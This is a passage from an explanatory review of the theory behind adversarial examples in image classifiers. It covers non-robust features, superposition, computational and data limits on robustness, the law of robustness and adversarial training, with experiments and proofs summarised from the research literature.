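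Averaged over target classes, the mean squared change needed to make a network choose a particular wrong class was 2 to 4 times as large as the change needed to cause any wrong answer. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that the extra change becomes negligible as dimensions are added, but their proof relies on the same limit on density that their own measurements cast doubt on.

### Geometry inside the network

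*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the sphere theorems probably don't explain practical adversarial examples by themselves. Geometry may still contribute in other ways.

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) make the opposite assumption, that data occupies a thin surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Training places the class boundary correctly along the surface, but many directions lead away from it and the network has seen no examples there, so it may misclassify points just off the surface. This can't be the whole explanation, since Gilmer and colleagues found errors on the spheres themselves, but it suggests that better training could help. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that nearest-neighbour classifiers and a form of adversarial training become robust with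 enough examples, although adversarial training can need far more of them.

Concentration can also produce adversarial examples through a network's weights. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that many networks with random weights have adversarial examples, using concentration among the rotations of a high-dimensional space. Rotating an input slightly has much the same effect as rotating the random weights that process it, and a small rotation of the weights is usually enough to change the answer. The proof makes no assumptions about the data, so adversarial examples would exist even if the classes were well separated. Earlier work by Daniely and Shacham showed that gradient descent finds such examples in some random fully connected networks. But these results describe untrained networks, and training changes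 the weights to fit the data.

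## Whether adversarial examples come from the features networks learn

High-dimensional geometry allows networks to be far more robust than they are, so it can't fully explain their weakness. Another possible cause is the patterns that networks learn to rely on. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the right answer but that an attacker can reverse with a small change. If so, networks trained on similar photographs would share a weakness that an attacker could exploit without seeing the target's code.

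### Useful patterns that a small change can flip

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they distinguish three cases:

- A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, so that its sign tends to match the label.
- It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst change within the budget to every image.
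- It is useful but non-robust if it predicts the label on unaltered images and fails under attack.

Suppose every picture in one class contains a faint checkerboard that raises or lowers each colour value by 2 brightness steps, and every picture in the other class contains the opposite checkerboard. If the values also vary at random by about 40 steps, nobody could see the pattern. But a feature that compares all 3,072 values with the checkerboard averages the random variation down to about 0.7 steps (40/√3,072), so its sign gives the right class 99.7% of the time. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8 steps can move the checkerboard's strength from +2 to −6. On the scale in the definition, this lowers the feature's usefulness from 0.94 to −2.8.

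A large difference in overall brightness would be a robust feature. If one class were 50 steps brighter than average and the other 50 steps darker, the same attacker could only reduce an image's difference from the average from 50 steps to 42.

Standard training lowers the loss by using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. For example, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer found that networks learned to classify photographs from only the finest detail, which looks meaningless to people.

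Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a case simple enough for proofs, in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points. The most accurate classifier gives a large weight to directions in which the points vary little, because even a small difference there helps tell the classes apart. An attacker limited by L2 distance can cross that difference with a small change to the input. For a fixed total amount of variation, the classifier is least vulnerable when the data vary equally in every direction.

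### Training on the wrong labels

To find out whether real adversarial examples contain useful patterns, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on nothing else:

1. They trained an ordinary network on ordinary images.
2. They changed each training image slightly, until the network assigned it to a chosen target class. A picture of a dog, for example, might become a "cat" to the network while still looking like a dog.
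3. They labelled the changed image with the target class, so the dog's new label was "cat".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and labels.
5. They tested it on unaltered images with the correct labels.

In one version, they picked the target class at random. In the other, they used a fixed rule, so that all images of one class got the same wrong label. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test images. (Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.)

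| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, target class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test, even though its accuracies are lower. If the rule relabels dogs as cats, a network that learned from the visible content of the pictures would call every new dog a cat and get almost nothing right. The network reached 43.7%, so it must have learned from the faint changes, and what it learned must also hold in unaltered photographs.

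A second experiment removed the faint patterns instead. Ilyas and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and, for each training image, adjusted an unrelated picture until the network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to the training image. Ordinary training on the adjusted pictures produced a network with good robust accuracy on the original test images. When they built the pictures with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Whether ordinary training produces a vulnerable network therefore depends partly on the data.

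### What an attacker needs if the weakness is in the data

If useful patterns cause the weakness, an attacker with similar data doesn't need the target's weights. A substitute network trained on the same kind of photographs will probably learn many of the same patterns, and changes that reverse them should fool both networks. This could explain why the best transfer attack described earlier fooled a network on nine in ten images without ever querying it. Obfuscating the target wouldn't help, because it would still respond to the same patterns.

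Ilyas and colleagues tested part of this explanation. They made adversarial examples with a ResNet-50, relabelled them by a fixed rule and trained networks of five different designs on them. When networks of the same five designs were trained normally, the ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from the relabelled images. The explanation predicts this result, though it is a correlation in a small sample.

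Keeping the training data secret would help only if the attacker couldn't collect similar data. A defender can also try to make the network use different patterns, as adversarial training does, but that changes the function the network computes rather than hiding it.

### Leaks, copies and definitions

The journal *Distill* published several comments on the experiment, with replies. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even the researchers who began as sceptics replicated and extended the findings. Their criticisms still narrow what the experiment proves.

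*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that the changed images can also contain faint traces of robust features. In the random version, these traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains how this happens, using the example of a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs and that an attacker can move by 0.1. Random labels make the feature's original value uninformative, but the attack adds 0.1 to every picture labelled "cat" and subtracts 0.1 from every picture labelled "dog", and a network can learn from that small difference.

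The fixed rule prevents this. Under that rule, pictures labelled "dog" are cats with a feature value of 0.9, and pictures labelled "cat" are dogs with a feature value of −0.9. A network that learned from this feature would get new pictures wrong, so the leak can't explain the 43.7%.

Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the second network was copying the first. He showed that networks can also learn from ordinary images that another network has mislabelled. If a network labels every picture with a green background "frog", a second network trained on its answers will associate green with frogs, which is often right. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they also think the second network copies features. It can't be copying the weights, because the experiment also works between networks of different designs. The copied features must also be useful on real photographs, because otherwise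 the second network would do badly on them.

The definition also has a weakness, which Goh pointed out in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019). Adding a useless, fragile signal to a robust, useful feature produces a mixture that counts as useful and non-robust, even though only the useless part is fragile. Engstrom and colleagues accept this but argue that such mixtures couldn't produce their result, because an attack would reverse only the useless part and leave the useful part paired with the wrong label.

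### Adversarial examples that carry nothing useful

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that don't depend on any useful pattern. He started with a target network and ten others of the same design, all trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. Ordinary PGD lowers the target's loss on the wrong class. Nakkiran lowered a sum of two losses:

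loss of the target on the wrong class + average loss of the ten other networks on the correct class

This favours changes that fool the target while the other networks still classify the image correctly. If a change fooled the target by reversing a pattern that all the networks used, it would fool the others too, and the second term would rise.

He then tested whether the examples transferred to a newly trained network, and repeated the relabelling experiment by moving every label to the next class. The last two columns show how often the network trained on the relabelled images classified unaltered test images correctly, and how often it gave the class after the correct one.

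| Attack | Fools the target | Fools a new network | Correct class | Next class along |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's examples fooled the target network almost every time but rarely fooled other networks. A new network trained on them learned to associate the visible content with the false labels, and learned nothing useful about real photographs.

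Engstrom and colleagues accept that such examples exist. They say they claimed only that fixing a network's individual flaws won't remove the adversarial examples that useful features cause, not that useful features cause all of them. They also see the result as support for their account of transfer, because the examples that contained no learnable pattern didn't transfer either.

The table also poses a difficulty for them, because with ordinary PGD in L∞ the new network gave the next class more often than the correct one. It therefore relied more on the visible content than on the faint changes. Engstrom and colleagues report the opposite preference in their experiments, and Nakkiran's L2 results agree with theirs. His L2 budget was 2.5, five times the one used in the original CIFAR-10 experiment, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Faint patterns do carry some information,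 but how strongly a network prefers them depends on the attack that produced the images.

Nakkiran's examples are not a reason to hide the network, because the same target was also vulnerable to ordinary PGD examples, many of which transferred. An attacker who sees precise scores could probably also make Nakkiran's kind by estimating the target's gradient from queries and training the ten other networks.

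Nakkiran also showed that vulnerability can arise when the data contain no fragile pattern. Each image was entirely black (−1) or entirely white (+1), with pixel noise of up to 0.1, and one label in ten was wrong. A simple linear classifier can separate the two colours under any L∞ change of up to 0.9. But when he trained a network on 10,000 images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 could flip its answer on almost every test image. The network had been robust after one pass through the data. To fit the wrong labels, it then had to learn a function that changed sharply between nearly identical images.

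### Storing more features than there is room for

A layer with 20 neurons represents each image as a point in 20 dimensions. If it stores each feature as a direction in that space, only 20 features can be at right angles to one another. Networks can store more by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The cost is interference. Reading one feature also picks up part of every other feature that overlaps with it:

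reading for feature j = strength of j + sum over the other features of (strength × overlap with j)

On ordinary images, few features are active at once, so the interference between them stays small and the network can learn to ignore it. An attacker can activate many features together. Suppose a "cat" feature overlaps by 0.2 with each of 99 others, and the attacker can change each feature by 0.1. Changing "cat" directly raises the "cat" reading by 0.1. Changing each of the others in the direction that raises it adds another 99 × 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 2.

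In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed that superposition is a cause of adversarial examples. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, reports that vulnerability to these examples more than tripled as superposition formed in the small artificial networks Elhage's team studied.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended these experiments in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 networks to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. Such networks store more features when each is rarely active, so the researchers could control superposition by changing how often each feature appeared. They then measured how much an attack 10% the size of the input worsened the reconstruction. Vulnerability rose with the number of features stored per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 under an attack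 that Elhage's group designed for these networks.

Vulnerability increased with the overlap between features, except that it dropped when the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The arrangement of features therefore matters as well as the amount of overlap. Adversarial training reduced superposition, leaving about half as much interference between features as in ordinary networks. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict.

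Gorton and Lewis then studied ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet. Nobody can directly count the features in such a network, so they used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity using a large dictionary of features, only a few of them active at once. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately than that of ordinary ones, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. Adversarial examples also activated more features. In the last stage, the average number of active features rose from 126 on unaltered images to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under the one-step attack.

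This evidence is indirect. Adversarial training may make a layer's activity less detailed and easier to rebuild, whether or not it reduces the overlaps. Gorton and Lewis also could change robustness but not superposition in ResNet18, so they couldn't test whether reducing superposition would make a real network more robust. They say superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and suggest it may be the main one.

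### Testing superposition in image classifiers

Other researchers have tested the idea with mixed results. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) also estimates the number of features with sparse autoencoders, but finds that adversarial training reduces it when the task is hard for the network's size and can increase it when the network has capacity to spare. If superposition were the main cause of adversarial examples in every network, making a network robust should always reduce superposition.

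In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) began with an artificial task in which they could calculate the right answer after any change to the input. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The network has to pass the evidence for k classes through a layer of m neurons.

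They proved that the overlaps determine the most effective change to an input, which alters each input number in proportion to how far its direction in the layer points towards the wrong class and away from the right one. The attacker therefore also changes evidence for classes unrelated to either. PGD found nearly the same changes by itself, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). When the layer had as many neurons as there were classes, the overlaps disappeared, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

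Next, they trained vision transformers on photographs and narrowed the layer just before the final classification. When ten CIFAR-10 classes had to share two neurons, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the scores of uninvolved classes, with a correlation of 0.89. An attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". With ten neurons, the correlation was only 0.16. The effect also appeared without a narrow layer when strong weight decay, which keeps weights small, made the network use fewer dimensions.

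These correlations show that overlaps shape the attack, but they don't show that overlaps make it possible. Shi and colleagues point out that the transformers' robustness stayed low and roughly constant as the layer widened. If overlap in that layer had been the main problem, widening it should have helped. Features in earlier layers may still have overlapped, but the experiment didn't measure this.

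Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, but they do not claim it is necessary. ResNet18 and their 12-layer transformers are small by current standards, and Shi and colleagues say it is still unclear how common the mechanism is in deep networks generally.

### How hidden layers arrange the classes

A network might also be fragile because its hidden layers place images of different classes too close together. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, a paper that first appeared in September 2025, try to control this arrangement directly. They train one layer at a time and freeze it before training the next. Each layer's loss has two parts:

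layer loss = |distance between classes / distance within classes − α| + β × classification error

Here α is the desired ratio, set slightly above 1, and β controls how much the classification error counts. The first part keeps images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, without collapsing a class to a single point.

Ren and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on MNIST and on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 images. The networks were about as accurate as ones trained in the usual way, and their accuracy fell more slowly under attack, especially when the researchers classified from the deeper layers. The researchers attribute this slower fall to the activity in those layers, which varied more smoothly with the input.

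Their main experiments used only random noise and the one-step gradient attack. A network with a masked gradient can also do well against that attack, so these results don't establish that the arrangement makes the networks robust. The outputs of the networks' neurons also level off for large inputs, which can shrink the gradient. A many-step attack and a query attack would be much better tests.

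### What each account predicts about transfer

| Proposed source | Prediction about transfer | Test so far |
|---|---|---|
| Useful, non-robust features | Examples transfer between networks that learn the same patterns | Five network designs and Nakkiran's examples fit the prediction |
| Flaws of one network | Examples rarely transfer | True of examples that Nakkiran built to avoid transferring |
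| Superposition | Examples transfer between networks whose features overlap in the same way | Confirmed on an artificial task |
| Arrangement of classes in hidden layers | No specific prediction | None |

Stevinson and colleagues tested the superposition prediction by changing how the evidence for different classes occurred together. When the evidence for each class was independent, each network arranged its features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes came in pairs that tended to appear together, 33% transferred. When the evidence linked all the classes in a ring, the networks arranged their features in almost the same way, and 98% transferred.

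In the artificial task, the vulnerability came from how the networks stored the evidence, and it disappeared when they had enough room for that evidence. Flaws in storage can therefore transfer too, if the data lead different networks to the same flaws. This weakens one argument for the feature account, because Engstrom and colleagues treat transfer as a sign that an adversarial example uses a pattern that is useful in the data.

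Under both accounts, networks trained on similar photographs should share weaknesses, so a high transfer rate doesn't show which is right. Stevinson and colleagues found that transformers trained from different starting points had similar overlaps between classes, but they demonstrated the link to transfer only on the artificial task. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could also explain the relabelling experiment, because an attack might activate combinations of useful features that interfere with one another, but they didn't test this. Researchers could test the two accounts by training networks on the same photographs, changing only how much their features overlap, and measuring whether transfer changes. They don't yet have a reliable way to control that overlap throughout a real network.

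## Whether robust networks exist but are hard to learn

High-dimensional geometry doesn't rule out robust image classifiers, and human vision suggests that they exist, but ordinary training doesn't produce them. Finding one might take more computation, more data or a larger network than developers have used. Researchers have proved that each of these obstacles exists for some tasks, most of them constructed for the proofs. They have also proved that training can produce a fragile network even when a robust one of the same design exists.

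Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why all known classifiers were vulnerable:

- No robust classifier exists.
- Finding one takes too much training data.
- The data are sufficient, but finding one takes too much computation.
- Nobody has discovered the right algorithm yet.

They constructed a task for which the third reason is the true one, at least for a large family of learning algorithms.

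### A pattern in secret directions

In this task, each input is a list of d numbers. The inputs follow a bell curve in almost every direction, but along a few secret directions they cluster around certain points, which differ between the two classes.

A simplified version has one secret direction. In class A, the value along it is −1 or +1, with equal probability. In class B, it is 0 two-thirds of the time and otherwise −1.73 or +1.73, again with equal probability. The two sets of values are at least 0.73 apart, so anyone who knows the direction can classify an input correctly even after a small change. But in both classes the values have an average of 0, an average square of 1 and an average cube of 0, like the standard bell curve. Someone who doesn't know the direction and checks only these averages will see no difference. The average fourth power is 1 in class A and 3 in class B, so checking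 it would distinguish the classes. The real task therefore uses longer lists of values whose averages also match for higher powers.

Bubeck and colleagues proved that any algorithm that uses the training data only through averages, each known to within a small error, needs exponentially many of them to find a robust classifier. Most known learning algorithms work this way, including the gradient descent that trains neural networks. Their proof doesn't cover nearest-neighbour classification, but they expect that method to fail too.

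So far, the task is too hard for even an ordinary classifier to learn. Adding one more number to each input, 0 for one class and a small value ρ for the other, makes ordinary learning easy. Any standard method finds this number and classifies almost perfectly, but an attacker who can change the input by more than ρ can erase it. In the previous section's terms, the extra number is a useful, non-robust feature, and the classifier depends on it because the robust pattern is too hard to find.

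### Random bits and bits that only look random

A second paper by Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018), extended the result to every efficient learning algorithm, under a cryptographic assumption. Each input is now a string of bits. In one class the bits are truly random, and in the other a pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that only looks random.

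A robust classifier exists because the generator's outputs are rare. With 500-bit seeds and 1,000-bit outputs, at most 2⁵⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings are outputs. Suppose a classifier with unlimited time labels a string "generated" if it differs from some output in at most 50 bits. An attacker who may flip up to 50 bits can't change the label of an output. They can get a random string labeled "generated" only if it is already within 100 bits of an output, which is true of fewer than one in two billion random strings.

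Nobody could run that classifier, because it would have to search through all the outputs. Bubeck and colleagues therefore chose a generator with a trapdoor, a secret that makes its outputs easy to recognise. The secret is two large prime numbers whose product is N. The generator repeatedly takes square roots modulo N, where only remainders after division by N count, and outputs 1 for each odd result and 0 for each even one.

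For N = 7 × 11 = 77 and a starting value of 4, the next number is 9, because 9² = 81 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 77. The rule always takes the square root that is itself a square in this arithmetic. The numbers after that are 25, 16 and 4 again, so the output is 1, 1, 0, 0. Anyone who knows the two primes can compute these roots quickly. Each generated input begins with its seed, so they can also work out the remaining bits and compare them with the input's.

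An efficient algorithm that learned to classify these strings noticeably better than chance, without knowing the primes, could tell the output from random bits. This would contradict the quadratic residuosity assumption, under which recognising squares in this arithmetic is infeasible when N is large.

As before, an extra bit that gives the label makes the task easy to learn without robustness. An attacker can set this bit to 0 in every input, and then no efficiently learned classifier does better than guessing. This attack requires no knowledge of the classifier, so Q, the share of inputs safe from efficient attackers with query access, is at most about 50%, and obfuscating the classifier would not help. In the construction by Garg and colleagues, the hard problem limited the attacker instead of the learner.

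### Robust classifiers that nobody can run or nobody can train

The trapdoor is less useful than it first appeared because it recognises only intact outputs, as Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) pointed out in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*. If an attacker has flipped some bits, the owner of the primes has to try every way of flipping them back. There are 166 million ways to flip three bits of a 1,000-bit string and about 10²³ ways to flip ten. The efficient classifier can therefore tolerate only a small, fixed number of changes, however long the string is.

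Degwekar and colleagues solved this with an error-correcting code. Their task uses a function F with a secret key, which maps each string x to one bit that looks random to anyone without the key.

- A class 0 input is the label bit 0, followed by the encoded pair x and F(x).
- A class 1 input is the label bit 1, followed by the encoded pair x and the opposite of F(x).

Someone with the key can decode the pair, compute F(x) and check which class the pair belongs to, even if an attacker has flipped an eighth of the bits. Without the key, anyone who has lost the label bit must predict F, which is infeasible if one-way functions exist. An efficient robust classifier therefore exists, but no efficient algorithm can learn it from examples.

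If F is replaced with a function that no efficient program can compute better than by guessing, no efficient robust classifier exists, although one with unlimited time does. In the keyed task, a developer who was given the key could install the robust classifier without any training, but here there is no efficient one to install. Classifying photographs is probably not a task of this second kind, since people classify slightly altered photographs quickly and well.

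Another of their tasks shows that a model can learn the data well and still be fragile. The task is to tell whether a string belongs to a certain random code or is a member of that code with every bit flipped. Given enough examples, an efficient algorithm can learn to classify unaltered strings and to generate new ones of both classes. But if an attacker flips a few bits at random, no efficient algorithm can do better than guessing, assuming that a version of the learning-parity-with-noise problem is hard.

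### What a hard task would give cryptographers

The tasks that use a trapdoor or a secret key have cryptography built into them. Degwekar and colleagues proved that any task where an efficient robust classifier exists but is hard to learn can be turned into a one-way function, so some cryptography is unavoidable in such tasks.

Suppose a robust classifier exists, but an efficient attacker defeats every classifier that an efficient algorithm can learn. Someone runs this attacker on inputs from both classes and sorts the altered inputs into two piles by their original class. The piles must be very different, because the robust classifier can still tell them apart. But no efficiently learned program can, because that program would be a classifier that withstands the attacker. Cryptographers know how to build a one-way function from two sources of data that are very different but that no efficient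 test can distinguish. If the task has certain other properties, it also yields a weak form of public-key encryption.

They call the result "win-win" because either robust classifiers can be learned efficiently or the failure to learn them produces a useful cryptographic tool. They would be very surprised if classifying images produced public-key encryption, so they tentatively conclude that when a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient way to learn one probably exists but hasn't been found yet.

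The proof doesn't show that robust networks are easy to learn. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, so getting one from photographs would be surprising but not contradictory. The theorem also requires a single attacker who defeats every learned classifier, which Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge weakens the result. Real attacks usually adapt to the network, so learning could be hard in a way the theorem doesn't cover. Finally, "efficient" includes any running time that grows polynomially, so an efficient training method could still take too long to use in practice.

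### When robustness needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a task in which only the amount of data matters. The two classes are bell-shaped clouds of points in d dimensions whose centres are exact opposites. One training example is enough to classify new points with at most 1% error. But for an L∞ budget of ε, the number of examples needed for a robust classifier grows roughly as ε²√d, whatever the algorithm or type of model.

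Suppose the data have 3,072 dimensions, every coordinate of the centres is +1 or −1, and each coordinate varies around its centre with a standard deviation of 4. A linear classifier trained on one example can use that example as its weights. Each weight is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels out over 3,072 coordinates, so the classifier gets more than 99% of new points right.

Noise in the weights helps an attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.5, because every weight adds to the attack's effect in proportion to its size, even if it carries no information. The attack fools this classifier on about 98% of points. Averaging ten examples cuts this noise to about a third, and the same attack then succeeds on less than 1% of points.

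The lower bound holds even if the attacker makes only one fixed change per class and doesn't know the classifier, so hiding the model can't make up for too little data in this task either.

Robustness doesn't always require more training examples. In a second task, each coordinate is exactly −1 or +1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to −1 or +1 needs no extra data, because rounding removes any change smaller than 1. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding such a rounding step gave almost the best robust accuracy known in 2018 against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel.

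Schmidt and colleagues also found signs of a data shortage on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network learned to classify its training images correctly under attack, so it had enough capacity to fit them robustly. But it classified only 47% of test images correctly under attack, which was among the best results at the time.

Bubeck and colleagues argue that a robust classifier needs only moderately more data if computing time is unlimited. The learner can test every candidate classifier on the training examples under attack and keep the best one. The probability that a bad candidate does well by luck falls exponentially with the number of examples, so the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With 2ᵈ candidates, on the order of d examples are enough.

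This counts as evidence against a data shortage only if the list of candidates isn't too long. When the data come from an image generator, the number of training images the proof requires grows with the generator's number of weights multiplied by its number of layers. For a generator with ten million weights, that is far more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Fewer might be enough in practice, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

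### The law of robustness

A network can also be too small to be robust. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a function's output changes as its input moves. If the constant is L, moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most L × r. For inputs scaled to a length of about 1, a robust function has a constant near 1.

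Their law covers networks with p parameters that fit n training examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. Up to constants and logarithmic factors:

Lipschitz constant ≥ √(nd/p)

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. A network with 1.5 million parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 10. Lowering that minimum to 1 would take about 154 million parameters. Roughly 50,000 are enough to fit the labels without any robustness.

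The proof counts how many functions could fit the data by luck. In the high-dimensional spaces the law assumes, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L has almost the same value nearly everywhere, so the chance that it fits n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least nd/L², which rearranges to the law. The limit is nearly exact, because a function made of one smooth bump around each training example fits any labels with a Lipschitz constant near 1 and needs only n(d + 1) parameters.

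The law depends on several assumptions:

- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the property that makes gently sloping functions nearly constant. Bell-curve data, points on a sphere and mixtures of such data have it.
- The labels are partly random, and training fits some of that randomness.
- The weights are not astronomically large.
- The error is the squared difference between output and label, and distances are L2.

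The factor d comes from assuming isoperimetry. Without that assumption, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a bound of only √(n/p). For the same CIFAR-10 network this is about 0.18, which is too small to rule anything out. According to *The Price of Robustness* (2026), a follow-up about classifiers, assuming isoperimetry improves on the general-purpose bound only for functions whose Lipschitz constant is below about √d.

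Photographs vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so the true d is probably smaller. Bubeck and Sellke guessed, in a comparison they call "highly speculative", that MNIST has 15 to 150 effective dimensions, which would require 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments, networks had become robust on MNIST with 200,000 to 3 million parameters. For ImageNet they estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as in the networks researchers were then training for robustness.

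Even where it applies, the law doesn't prove that typical images have adversarial examples, because the Lipschitz constant measures only a function's steepest slope. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while being almost flat on average. The law also doesn't apply if training stops before the network fits the noise. Stopping early would have kept the network robust in Nakkiran's task with black and white images.

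### Where training starts

Even when a network is large enough to be robust, training still has to find robust weights among all those that fit the data, and it starts from random weights, which often already make a network fragile. Daniely and Shacham proved this only for fully connected networks that get narrower from layer to layer. Later work removed the limits on width and showed that a single gradient step can find an adversarial example.

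*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* extends the result to convolutional networks of any fixed depth. For activation functions that are symmetric around zero, only the first layer has to be random and convolutional. The theorem guarantees an adversarial change whose size is on the order of 1/√d of the input's length, but here d counts only the values at each position of the input. A colour image has three values per pixel, so the guarantee is not useful for colour images.

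A fully connected first layer treats all 3,072 values as one position, which makes the guarantee stronger. By the paper's formula, such a random network has a 95% chance of having an adversarial example within a distance of about 20% of the input's length. That is still a much larger change than the usual budgets allow. The proof also gives no method for finding the example, so it limits E, the share of inputs safe from any attacker, but not W or Q.

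### Where training ends

A network that is fragile before training may not be fragile afterwards. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studied the end of training, using two-layer networks trained by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier work had shown that once such a network classifies all its training examples correctly, further training pushes it towards solutions that separate the classes with small weights.

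A preference for small weights makes a linear classifier more robust, because small weights mean a gentle slope. In a two-layer network, the same preference can reduce robustness. Suppose there are 1,024 training examples in 3,072 dimensions, all at right angles to one another and each about 55 long. An attacker can reach the boundary of even the most robust linear classifier with a change of 1.7. A two-layer network can give each example its own neuron, which stays off for all the others. Vardi and colleagues proved that fooling this network takes a change of more than 13.

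But giving every example its own neuron takes much larger weights in total than sharing neurons among the examples, so training is biased toward sharing. The attacker can then add to an input a small multiple of every example from one class and subtract the same multiple of every example from the other. Each of these changes shifts the output slightly, and the shifts add up, as in the linear classifier from the first section. Vardi and colleagues proved that the trained network, however wide, fails under a change on the order of √(d/n), the same scale as for the linear classifier.

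The same change, with its sign reversed for one class, fools the network on every training example. It depends only on the training data, so it also fools every other network of this kind trained on the same data. An attacker who has the data doesn't need to see or query the network.

This proof covers only training examples and requires fewer of them than input dimensions. In experiments, the same change also flipped almost all the labels in much larger datasets. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to new inputs and any number of training examples, provided the data form well-separated clusters. They proved that the preference for small weights leads the network to a solution that classifies new inputs accurately but is fragile, even though a robust solution exists.

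Both theorems cover two-layer networks trained until the loss approaches zero. Modern image networks have dozens of layers, are trained in steps of finite size and usually stop training earlier. The data in the theorems are also unlike photographs, which share broad patterns of light and dark and so are rarely close to right angles to one another. For inputs of 3,072 values, the conditions set by Frei and colleagues allow at most nine clusters if each value varies by about 0.02 around its centre, and none at the largest variation they consider. The same bias may well operate outside these conditions, but the proofs don't cover networks trained on photographs.

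## How much of the vulnerability training removes

The fragile networks in the previous section learned from unaltered examples. Adversarial training uses examples that an attack has changed, so it alters the function the network computes instead of hiding it. On CIFAR-10, the best networks trained this way classify about three-quarters of test images correctly even when the attacker has the weights, while an ordinary network gets none right.

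### Training against an attack

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small after the worst change within the budget. Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave this objective its usual form in 2017:

minimise over the weights: average over training images of [largest loss at x + δ, for any change δ within ε]

Nobody can feasibly compute the largest loss exactly for a large network, so training uses an attack to approximate it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe a typical recipe for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255:

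1. Add a random change within the budget to each image in a batch.
2. Take ten PGD steps of 2/255 to raise the loss, keeping every colour value within 8/255 of the original.
3. Compute the loss on the changed images with their original labels, and adjust the weights to lower it.
4. Repeat with the next batch, so that the attack always targets the current weights.

The attack makes each update about nine times as expensive as an ordinary one.

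In the checkerboard example from the section on features, a network that relies on the faint pattern has a high loss on the changed images, so training reduces the pattern's weight. The large difference in brightness survives the same attack, so the network can keep using it.

Many recipes use a variant called TRADES, which has two terms:

loss = error on the unaltered image + β × difference between the outputs for the unaltered and changed images

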